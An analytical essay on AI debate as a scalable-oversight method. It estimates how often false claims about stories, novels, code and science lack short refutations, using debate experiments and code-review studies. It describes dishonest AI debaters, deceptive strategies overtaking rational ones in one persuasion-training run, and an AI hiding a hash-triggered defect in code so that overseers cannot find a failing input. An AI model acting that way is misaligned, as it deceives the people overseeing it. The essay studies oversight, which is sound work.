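The selection of questions probably matters more. Pang and colleagues dropped 883 of their 7,620 questions (11.6%) because most readers didn't agree on an answer or most considered the question ambiguous or unanswerable. Michael and colleagues then kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Many of the dropped questions were presumably badly written. But careful readers will also tend to disagree about a false answer if nothing in the story clearly rules it out, so these filters would remove the questions we want to count. Nobody filters real oversight questions this way, because the answers aren't known in advance.

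Removing the questions that needed only a sentence or two had the opposite effect, because it took out the easiest refutations. The remaining questions are harder than a typical question about a story, but they still exclude the ones on which readers disagreed.

The debaters' feedback suggests that some doubtful questions remained after this filtering. Once the debaters knew the official answer, they rated 10% of the questions as equally arguable either way, several times the share in the error tags. The 10% can't be taken as a count of unrefutable claims, because if both answers are equally defensible, it is unclear that either is false. Michael and colleagues told judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so a judge could sometimes get these questions right by guessing what the writer had in mind.

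The wrong answers also came from people whose job was to write questions with one clearly correct answer. They wanted wrong answers that would tempt a hurried reader but that a careful reader could reject. An AI system that chose its own false claims would have no reason to limit itself to claims a careful reader could reject. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. They didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their debaters had no training in producing them and had to argue about a text that both sides could quote.

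They also point out that some knowledge may have no short justification, such as an expert's intuition built up from many examples. Questions about short stories rarely depend on that kind of knowledge, and they also don't show what happens when the hidden source is much longer, such as a novel.

### Debates between language models

The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used AI debaters. It again took hard questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, but only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

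In the final test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

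Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts for all 161 wrong verdicts and tagged the causes. Some of their tags match those of Michael and colleagues.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked an argument or evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Correct answer is difficult to demonstrate with quotations | no such tag | 26% |
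| Correct answer is implicit | 4% | 14% |
| Question hinges on slight differences in meaning | 8% | no such tag |

Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so the tag for answers that are difficult to demonstrate with quotations covers about 3% of all debate verdicts (26% of 12%). The tag for implicit answers covers a little under 2%. Together they cover 3% to 5%, depending on how much they overlap, which is roughly two to three times the upper estimate from the debates between people.

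These are percentages of verdicts, and each question received about ten debate verdicts. The 3% corresponds to about 15 wrong verdicts, which could all have come from a few difficult questions. If judges were guessing on those questions, each would produce about five wrong verdicts, so the 15 would come from three of the 47 questions, or 6%. Including the implicit answers could raise that to five questions, or about 10%.

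A second result gives a similar range. When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts on each question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. So the combined verdict was wrong on one or two of the 47 questions. If it did no better than a coin toss on questions without a short refutation, there would be about two to five such questions. But both calculations use the same verdicts, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

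It isn't clear why these figures are higher than those from the debates between people. The tag for answers that are hard to demonstrate with quotations may cover cases that Michael and colleagues would have attributed to poor use of evidence. The AI debaters also had exactly three rounds, whereas the human judges in New York could ask for more rounds.

Khan and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the debaters. The story often contained a passage that clearly showed the correct answer or disproved something the dishonest debater had said, but the honest debater chose a different one. They also found that more persuasive debaters led AI judges to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more. That would be hard to explain if most of the wrong answers had been unrefutable.

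The quotation software was essential to this. When Khan and colleagues let the debaters argue without quotations, AI judges became less accurate, because a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story and the judge could not check it. A sentence from the story refutes a false claim only if the judge knows that the sentence is in the story. In a debate about code, the nearest equivalent to verifying a quotation would be running the program, but many other questions have no equally trusted check.

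### Very short debates and later experiments

In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published the first two experiments with debates on QuALITY questions, one with a single turn of debate and one with two turns. Neither significantly improved human judges' accuracy. Debates on similar questions went much better a year later, so the 2022 results don't show that the wrong answers had no short refutations.

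Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The earlier debates stopped after at most one rebuttal, so debaters didn't have to defend their arguments for long, and the judges couldn't ask questions. The judges could also look at the full text for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters.

The number of rounds is probably not the whole explanation. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and that letting human judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy.

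Later work that hides the story from the judge has mostly used older or smaller models. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran Khan and colleagues' code on 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in every role, but did not select for the most persuasive arguments. The judge answered 16 questions correctly without help, 33 after a debate and 34 after reading the story. With only 40 questions, the true difference between judging from a debate and judging from the story could be considerably larger than this one-question gap.

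Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They started with 35 debating instructions in seven styles, such as rationality and emotional appeal, and repeatedly kept and revised the ones that won most often. In one run with the smallest model and only ten questions, the instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, which supports Khan and colleagues' finding. But in another run with that model, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two of 20 rounds of revision. That lends some support to the worry that dishonest debaters would improve if they had more training than the students in New York did.

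Nobody appears to have published a hidden-text debate experiment with the leading models of 2026. Such an experiment would need new stories, because the old ones are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that an AI judge might already know them from its training data.

Recent experiments with newer models have mostly hidden nothing from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that most of the positive results for debate come from experiments that withhold the reference material from the judge, and that withholding it is a poor substitute for using a judge who is less capable than the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise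 describes the judge's handicap in the QuALITY experiments as artificial.

Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, has agreed that QuALITY is a narrow test. The team had also tried tasks without hidden information, where debate didn't improve the judge's performance.

The difference matters for how often unrefutable claims arise, because whether a claim can be refuted depends partly on what the judge knows. Anyone who reads English can understand the objection that Pashkov planted an invoice, but few judges could assess an equally short objection from a chemist.

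Jiang and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on three sets of expert-level questions, with nothing hidden from them. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the two experts could instead change their minds and adopt each other's answers, the judges were right 62.1% of the time. On some questions, then, one expert probably persuaded the other with an argument that the judge couldn't have assessed alone.

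Human judges did somewhat better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments in turns of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. More than two in five verdicts were still wrong, compared with about one in eight in Khan and colleagues' debates. The experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so some of the errors probably reflect stubbornness rather than a lack of refutations. The debaters also had no source from which to show verified quotations, so a judge who doubted a true statement could not check it.

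## False claims about whole books

People can read the stories in those debates in under an hour. A novel takes at least eight hours, so a judge assessing a claim about one depends much more on what the debaters quote. Two annotation studies from 2024 recorded how much text a reader needs to check a claim about a novel.

### Claims written to be hard to check

In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, NoCha, to test how well AI models understand long texts. They asked 23 readers to write pairs of claims about novels they had read. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character, and the two differ only in the false information. The dataset has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, which average 98,500 words.

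One example on NoCha's website comes from the mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The false claim is that a character named Nusis works out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the true claim is that she can't. The object is actually the cure for a poison, not a key, so a debater could refute the false claim immediately by quoting the passage that reveals this.

For 121 pairs about eight of the books, readers also recorded how much text someone would need to check each claim.

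| Text needed | True claims | False claims | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two consecutive sentences | 18.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| One passage of up to three or four paragraphs | 43.8% | 39.7% | 39.7% |
| Information scattered through the book | 38.0% | 47.1% | 47.9% |

Karpinska and colleagues describe the last category as reasoning over the full book, but their instructions to the readers required only that the relevant information be scattered. A claim that depended on two sentences a hundred pages apart would qualify.

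One false claim in the dataset is that none of the writers on a train went on an excursion, because they had to stay for a festival event. A writer called Juliet did go. Someone checking the claim without help would have to keep track of who is a writer and who went where. A debater who already knows about Juliet needs two quotations, one showing that she is a writer and another showing that she went.

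A more recent paper, *Narrative World Model* (2026), also suggests that scattered evidence can be much shorter than the book. Given only the chapters containing the evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered all 176 questions about fiction that required combining several facts. Those chapters typically made up less than a fifth of the story so far. This is a fairly weak test, because each question came with a list of the chapters that supported its answer, and a question that depended on a whole book would be unlikely to have a short list.

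False claims needed scattered evidence more often than true ones did. A pair counts as scattered if either of its claims needs scattered evidence, so the percentages imply that only the false claim needed it in 12 pairs and only the true claim in one. We would expect this if many of the false claims describe events that never happened, because a reader can confirm a real event from the scene where it happens but has no scene to check for an invented one.

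The instructions for writing the claims affect these percentages in both directions. Karpinska and colleagues wanted false claims that were long and hard to verify, which probably raised the share that needed scattered evidence. They also wanted claims that were indisputably false, which excluded matters of interpretation. Other readers of the same books checked 152 of the claims and agreed with the original label on 148. The set therefore contains almost no claims that careful readers would dispute, which are the ones most likely to lack a short refutation.

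In 2024 the best model on this dataset, GPT-4o, labelled both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reported 67.4% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and by August 2025 models had largely mastered the dataset's public portion, which covers classic novels. These scores do not measure how long a refutation has to be. The 2024 models failed on about 40% of the pairs that one or two sentences could settle, so they often missed very short evidence.

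### Errors in AI-written summaries

Nobody designed the false claims in the second study to be difficult. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, had five AI models summarise 26 recent books and then used GPT-4 to split the summaries into 3,158 separate claims. Fourteen people who had already read the books judged each claim, explained their decision and quoted evidence where they could. They rated 2,422 claims as accurate, 417 as partly supported, 247 as unfaithful to the book and 71 as impossible to verify. (The counts for individual models give one more unfaithful claim, for a total of 248.)

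Kim and colleagues then sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by the kind of reasoning needed to reject them. They left out the other 42 because the readers' explanations were unclear. A claim could receive more than one label, and the shares below add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of labels, not claims.

| Reasoning needed | Share | False claim | Reader's reason for rejecting it | What an honest debater could show |
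|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 36.8% | Maggie had a brief affair with a doctor named Danny | The book says they are married | One sentence |
| Indirect | 50.2% | Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences | Jack comes from a rich family and Alex has no such background | A few passages about their lives |
| Subjective | 7.2% | Forest is torn between protecting Iris and confronting his past actions | He makes no real effort to confront his past | Scenes in which he thinks only of Iris, which the liar can answer with any sign of guilt |
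| Outside information | 5.7% | *Wildfire* is the first book in its series | It is the second | A list of the series, which isn't in the book |

The first and last kinds have short refutations, although the last would cause trouble in an experiment that allowed only quotations from the book. Some claims in the indirect half, like the one about Alex and Jack, conflict with several passages taken together. For others, the reader argued only that nothing in the book supports the claim. When Kim and colleagues classified the readers' arguments separately, 19.4% were of this second type.

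Readers often couldn't fully support their rejection of a claim with quotations from the book. They quoted evidence for every part of their reasoning for only a little over half of the unfaithful claims (the paper gives both 51.6% and 56.1%). For 7.7%, they quoted nothing because they found nothing relevant. For roughly another 19%, they supported part of their reasoning but found nothing to quote for the rest. So for about 27% of unfaithful claims, someone who knew the book and had it open couldn't fully document the objection.

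### An event that never happened

One summary of the novel *Yellowface* says that Patricia, the mother of a dead writer, confronts June after discovering that June has sold the writer's manuscript. The reader who rejected this claim wrote only that Patricia never confronts June. No sentence in the book states this, so a judge working alone would have to read all 87,600 words to verify it.

The honest debater can make the task much smaller by asking the liar to quote the confrontation. If the liar quotes nothing, the judge has good reason to reject the claim. If the liar quotes some other conversation between the two women, the honest debater can quote the lines around it, and the judge has to read only about a page. This requires software that verifies quotations, as in the short-story debates.

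The liar's best reply is probably that the confrontation is only implied. The debaters would then argue over hints, which are harder for a judge to assess than whether a scene exists. The judge also can't dismiss the reply outright, because novels do imply things without stating them. For example, Karpinska and colleagues include a true claim that a ghost is benevolent, which the novel conveys through her actions without stating it.

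A judge who rejected every claim without a quotation would reject only a small share of the true ones. Kim and colleagues' readers cited no evidence for or against 107 of the 3,158 claims. Even if all 107 were accurate, they would make up only 4.4% of the accurate claims.

Even when a quotation exists, it may not convince an outsider. The readers' evidence averaged 195 tokens, or about 150 words, and Kim and colleagues found that it often made little sense to someone who hadn't read the book. Claims often used names while the quoted passages used pronouns. A debater could explain that "she" is Patricia, and the opponent would have a reason to object if this were wrong. The readers had no opponent, so their notes had to stand on their own, and Kim and colleagues thought that collecting fully self-contained evidence for every claim would sometimes be impossible.

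### A false claim about how a book is told

Another summary describes a novel's narrative as non-linear, with flashbacks and switches between "alternate worlds or viewpoints". The reader objected that the narrative is largely linear.

Part of this claim is as easy to challenge as the claim about Patricia's confrontation. If the novel has only one world and one viewpoint, the liar can't quote a switch to another. The "non-linear" part is harder to challenge because, as with the novel that was slightly more gloomy than cheerful, both debaters can quote scenes that suit them, such as a single flashback or two scenes in order.

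The debaters could instead list the chapters and say when each one takes place. If they disagreed about a date, the judge could read the start of that chapter. This turns a claim about the whole book into a series of small ones. But even if the debaters agree that three chapters out of 30 are out of order, they may still disagree about whether that makes the book non-linear, and quoting more of the book would not settle it.

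Claims about themes and style have the same problem. One reader in Kim and colleagues' study said that for claims about writing style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book." Another could tell immediately whether an abstract claim was true but struggled to find a quotation that proved it.

Kim and colleagues grouped claims about narrative style, setting and themes as "high-level". Direct reasoning accounted for 16.7% of the labels for these claims, compared with 46.5% for claims about events.

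### Claims about things the book leaves out

Asking for a quotation works only if the claim implies that there is something to quote. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied claims that usually don't imply this. They had AI models invent short backstories for 40 characters in 13 novels, and people who knew the novels well judged whether each backstory fitted. Of 795 backstories, 361 contradicted the book. The annotators first looked for a single detail that ruled the backstory out and found one in 94 cases, for example where a character born in Cambridge in the novel was said to be born in London. The other 267, or 74%, clashed only with the plot, a character's motives or the tone of the book.

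In one of these backstories, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, went to India and secretly studied a medical text, which gave him his later expertise in toxicology. The annotators rejected it because Faria never shows such expertise and doesn't speak Hindi. The honest debater can ask for a scene in which Faria shows his knowledge of poisons. But the liar can drop the claim of later expertise and say that Faria studied in secret and never needed to use what he learned. The supposed events took place before the novel begins, so the absence of a scene proves little.

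The 74% is higher than any figure from the other two studies, but it isn't a rate of unrefutable claims. Some of these backstories are implausible rather than impossible, and the annotators called Faria's studies "unlikely". Yu and colleagues also told the annotators to assume that nothing happened between the backstory and the start of the novel, which kept them from explaining contradictions away, but a liar in a debate wouldn't accept that rule.

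### How much difference an opponent makes

About half of the false claims in the first two studies needed scattered evidence or indirect reasoning. In the debates about short stories, at most about one in ten questions seemed to depend on a claim with no short refutation. The debates between people suggested a figure below 4%.

Some of this gap comes from the material. The novels are roughly 20 times as long as the stories, so the evidence can be more spread out. Karpinska and colleagues also asked for difficult claims, whereas the debate experiments used only questions that careful readers had all answered correctly. But the summaries that Kim and colleagues studied contained ordinary mistakes, and half of their labels were still for indirect reasoning. The lack of an opponent probably matters more there. A person checking a claim alone has to find the evidence and also make sure that nothing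 elsewhere in the book changes its meaning. In a debate, the liar has a strong incentive to look for anything that does.

If an honest debater can refute every unfaithful claim in the summaries except the subjective ones and the high-level ones that need indirect reasoning, roughly 12% would remain unresolved. Kim and colleagues' breakdown by type of claim contains 326 labels, and about 20 fall into each of those two groups, for a total of about 40.

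This share could be too high, since a debater could refute some high-level claims by asking for a quotation, and some of the subjective claims may not be false. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the 42 claims with unclear explanations and the 71 that readers couldn't verify. If half of those 71 were false and nobody could refute them, the share would rise to about 23%. The summaries also dealt mainly with characters and events, and only 11.2% of the errors were high-level. A model asked to assess a book's themes or style would make more high-level claims.

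## Code review and defects that one failing input can show

In code review, the main claim is that a program does what it should. One input that produces the wrong result is enough to refute it, as with the sorting function that turned 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3. If a computer can run the program on that input, the judge doesn't have to understand the code. This usually makes the claim much easier to refute than one about a novel's style or themes, which can require the whole book as evidence.

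The debaters do have to agree on the right result. If nobody has specified whether a sorted list should keep duplicates, the code's author can say that dropping the second 3 was intentional. Gaps like this occur even in published test sets. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions that debates about one collection of coding problems exposed mismatches between the written tasks and their tests.

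Debaters can also refute a claim about code without running the whole program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI system that submits a large change to some software. A critic says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library (code written by someone else), and the system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company is running a different version from the one documented, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

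This depends on the critic knowing where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider code that fails in a way neither debater can readily identify, so neither can show the judge a failing input. How often this happens depends partly on how unusual an input must be to make the program fail.

### How many conditions cause a failure

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions must hold at the same time for a program to fail. For example, one ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its air flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, so the number for that failure is two. In the terms used earlier, this number is the certificate size of the failure.

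Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. No failure they reviewed needed more than six conditions to trigger it. In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have found 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of the documented failures needed only one or two. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, gives the same limit of six for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

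A related idea is the small scope hypothesis, that most bugs show up on some small input, so trying every input up to a modest size will find them. The sorting function fits this, since it fails on a list of three numbers.

A failing input with 20 settings refutes the claim as well as one with two, because a computer can run either one for the judge. The number of conditions matters to the debater, who has to find the input. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 settings and ten possible values for each, which gives 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test. But each test covers thousands of combinations of values for four settings, so about 20,000 tests can cover all of them. Covering every combination for six settings would take at least a million. An AI debater could run a million tests on a fast program and then show the judge the one that failed.

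However, these numbers only cover failures that somebody noticed and explained. The medical device study began with 342 recalls, and 233 of them didn't contain enough information to count the conditions. Complicated failures are harder to diagnose, so they may well be more common among those 233. Complicated failures also occur less often in use. If each of a device's settings has ten equally likely values, a failure that needs particular values for two settings will occur about once in 100 uses. One that needs particular values for twelve will occur about once in a trillion uses, and probably nobody will ever report it.

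Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in systems still under development took more conditions to trigger than failures in released products. One might expect the reverse, because testing should leave mainly obscure bugs in software that has been on sale for years. The finding is some evidence against there being many complicated bugs in released software, but it again covers only the bugs that people reported.

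An AI system could also deliberately hide a defect by choosing what triggers it. For example, it could write a program that computes a cryptographic hash of each input (a value that nobody can feasibly reverse) and misbehaves only when the hash matches a stored value. Only the program's author would know which input causes the failure, and finding it would be as infeasible for the honest debater as factoring RSA-2048. The honest debater could still point to the line that compares the hashes and ask what it is for, which might persuade a judge to reject the program but wouldn't show the program failing.

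A program that does several things at once may fail only if events happen in a particular order, so an input that causes a failure once may work the next time. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing combinations of settings may be less effective for such software. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events left critical processes deadlocked, or stuck waiting for one another. A judge who ran such a program once might see nothing wrong, so the debater would need a recording of the failure or an explanation of how it could happen. Such an explanation can be short: one process holds a file and waits for the printer, while another holds the printer and waits for the file.

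### Debates about code that tests can grade

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a critic's objections help a weaker AI judge when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard from the proposer alone. This baseline is fairer than ordinary consultancy because the proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself.

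The experiment used 976 programming competition problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

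| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
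| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first falls to 7.3 points when the judge receives simpler instructions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. With only five pairings, we can't tell which of these two differences matters more.

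Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a debate in which the critic's objection worked. The task was to build a tree of *n* points, connected in levels below a single root, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given number *s*. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the sum can never be less than 2*n* − 1. The sum is lowest when every other point is attached directly to the root, because the root's subtree then has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 subtrees each have size 1.

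Without a critic, the judge tried the examples that came with the task and one trivial case, and accepted the program. The critic supplied a lower bound on the sum and a failing case. With three points and a target of 3, the program goes ahead even though the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge worked through the bound in a line of arithmetic, traced the case and rejected the program.

In another debate, the critic had an equally short refutation and lost. The program was correct for every *n* from 1 upwards, but the critic pointed out that it was wrong for *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, and confidently rejected the objection. The program had no such special case, and running it on 0 would have shown that it printed 4.

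Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. We expect this when a refutation is a single input, because little is left to argue about once the judge has checked it.

The experiment cannot measure how often wrong code lacks a short refutation, because its designers chose problems that automatic tests could grade. In the programming data, a solution counts as wrong only if it fails a test, so every wrong solution has at least one failing input and the share of unrefutable claims is zero before the debates begin. A puzzle solution counts as wrong only if it differs from the official grid, but the judge can't see that grid and the critic has to argue from the examples. Any benchmark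 with automatic tests has this limitation. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the areas they care most about, such as research proposals and long projects, have no such automatic check.

They also tried mathematics problems in which only the final answer counted. The models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, so the judge learned little about the answer when a critic refuted a step.

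Researchers at New York University had earlier tried to use code for debates judged by people who couldn't program. They showed each judge a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output the function would return. They ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, using GPT-4 Turbo in the first and Claude 3 Opus in the second. They then dropped the project because the models couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions, and made too many mistakes on harder questions whichever answer they were defending.

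One function counted the sentences that began with the word "I". For the input "Hello world", the correct answer is 0. A consultant assigned to defend 1 exposed the lie by claiming that the text met the condition in an abstract sense. On another question, a judge with no programming experience worked through the function by hand. The researchers didn't consider this a failure of debate, because judges had also done well with a single consultant, who had no opponent to expose the lies. They concluded that they hadn't created a realistic test of a persuasive liar. Questions about one function and one input are also hard to lie about, because the judge can check every step.

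### What reviewers object to

Reviewers often object to programs that pass every test. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. It separated functional defects, which can make a program fail when it runs, from defects that make the code harder to understand or change or break the project's standards. Of the genuine defects, 77% at the company and 85% among the students were of the second kind. No failing input can show such a defect, because fixing it doesn't change what the program does.

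Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues found much the same in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014). They classified more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during reviews in two projects. About 75% concerned maintainability and 25% concerned function. This is useful confirmation because they looked at what programmers changed, whereas Mäntylä and Lassenius looked at what reviewers said.

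So about three-quarters of what reviewers find cannot be shown by a failing test. This share depends on what happens before the review. The programmers Mäntylä and Lassenius studied had already tested their code, which removed many functional defects.

Some claims about maintainability can be refuted, so three-quarters should also not be treated as the share of unrefutable claims. In the company's reviews, about 45% of the maintainability defects concerned comments, names, layout and similar matters. A reviewer can refute a claim that the code follows the naming rules, for example, by quoting one rule and one name that breaks it. The other 55% concerned the structure of the code. These structural defects made up about 42% of all genuine defects (55% of 77%), compared with about 37% for the students.

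Many of these structural defects are still easy to show. A text search can reveal functions that nothing calls, and a reviewer can show that code repeats the work of an existing function by naming that function. Other defects require more judgment, such as code that belongs in a different part of the program.

The length of the company's review meetings gives a rough idea of how long objections took to explain. Seven of the nine meetings lasted 30 to 90 minutes, one lasted ten minutes and one lasted four hours. The total is 460 to 880 minutes for 388 findings, or about 1.2 to 2.3 minutes each. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted an issue as a defect only if the review team agreed it was one. So a group of programmers typically accepted an objection, including one about structure, in a couple of minutes.

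Those programmers were unusually well-prepared judges, though. They had read the code beforehand, and most worked on the same part of the product as its author. An outside judge might need far longer to see why a function is in the wrong place. We also can't learn anything from the meetings about bad design decisions that nobody on the team noticed or could explain.

Beller and colleagues found that between 7% and 35% of review comments led to no change, which hints at how often objections fail to persuade. Some of these comments were presumably wrong, and programmers may have agreed with others but decided the change wasn't worth the effort. The rest would be the most interesting for debate, because the reviewer and the programmer disagreed and one of them was wrong.

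Several claims that come up in reviews have no failing input, but they differ in what else could refute them.

| Claim | What could refute it, if false | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| There is no simpler way to write this | A simpler version that does the same thing | Thinking of it, and showing that it really does the same thing |
| The website will cope with the traffic on launch day | A trial with that much traffic, in which it slows down or crashes | Running a realistic trial |
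| This code will be easy to change | A likely change that requires edits in many places | Agreeing on which changes are likely |
| This design suits the project | Drawbacks that together outweigh its advantages | Agreeing on how much each one matters |

The claim about simplicity has a short refutation that may be hard to find, and refuting the claim about traffic takes a lot of work. The last two claims are closer to the example of the slightly gloomy novel, because the author can answer a list of drawbacks with a list of advantages.

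### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Researchers have recently studied whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, would accept AI-written changes to its code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 such changes for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The changes were written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all but 31 had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real problems in open-source software. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

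The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. For many of the changes in the second group, a failing input may well exist that the benchmark's tests didn't include. So only some of the defects in the half that the maintainers rejected are ones that no test could expose.

To allow for inconsistency, METR also had the maintainers review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. Without knowing which changes came from people, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 and turned down about 15. For those 15, the truth of "this change is good enough to accept" seems to depend on who is asked, or when. No refutation could settle such a claim until the debaters knew whose standard applied.

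The disagreement may be less serious than it sounds. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the disputes were probably over small details. They also worked without some of their usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change over time.

Writing the standard down in advance can reduce this kind of disagreement. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, does this. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Tests check whether the code works, automatic limits check whether it changes more than it should, and an AI model grades qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written instructions. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

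In one task, every warning in a program had to go through a single new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest straight to the screen. The program behaved exactly as it would have if every line had gone through the function, so no test of its output could detect the difference. The solution still failed, because the maintainer had made correct use of the function a condition of acceptance.

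A critic could briefly defend that decision by explaining that, if someone later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each warning will go there and the rest will still appear on the screen. A judge who can't program could follow this. The author could reply that nobody plans to make such a change, and the judge would have no way to tell whether the problem still matters. Under the maintainer's rule, which was set in advance, it matters even if nobody plans the change, so the dispute is settled.

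Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October, with larger tasks, stricter criteria and more kinds of work, including security fixes and speed improvements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. We can't tell from these scores how many of the problems a failing input could show, because they combine everything from failed tests to poor style.

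Writing the criteria also takes a long time. For the original benchmark, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, partly because they had to make sure the grading was fair by trying to cheat their own criteria and writing alternative solutions. This work turned a vague question about quality into a list of checkable claims. A supervisor reviewing dozens of AI-written changes a day couldn't do the same for each one, and would have to rely on general rules that don't anticipate every dispute.

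## Scientific advice and errors that can be pointed to

A judge who doubts a claim about a program can ask someone to run the program. A judge can seldom check scientific advice this way, because the main claim is about the world and the evidence for it may have taken years to collect. But an adviser also makes smaller claims, about what a calculation proves or what other researchers found, and many of these are as easy to refute as the claim that a program works, which a single failing input disproves.

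### Five kinds of false claim

| False claim | Shortest refutation | Does it need new data? |
|---|---|---|
| This equation follows from the previous one | The faulty step, corrected | No |
| The trial found a 30% reduction | The passage or data that give the real figure | No, but the debater may need the original data |
| Most studies find that the drug works | One misdescribed study, if the adviser has to list them, and otherwise a count | No |
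| No study shows that the drug does harm | One study that does | No |
| Coffee causes lung cancer, because coffee drinkers get it more often | A comparison between people with the same smoking habits | Only if nobody recorded who smoked |

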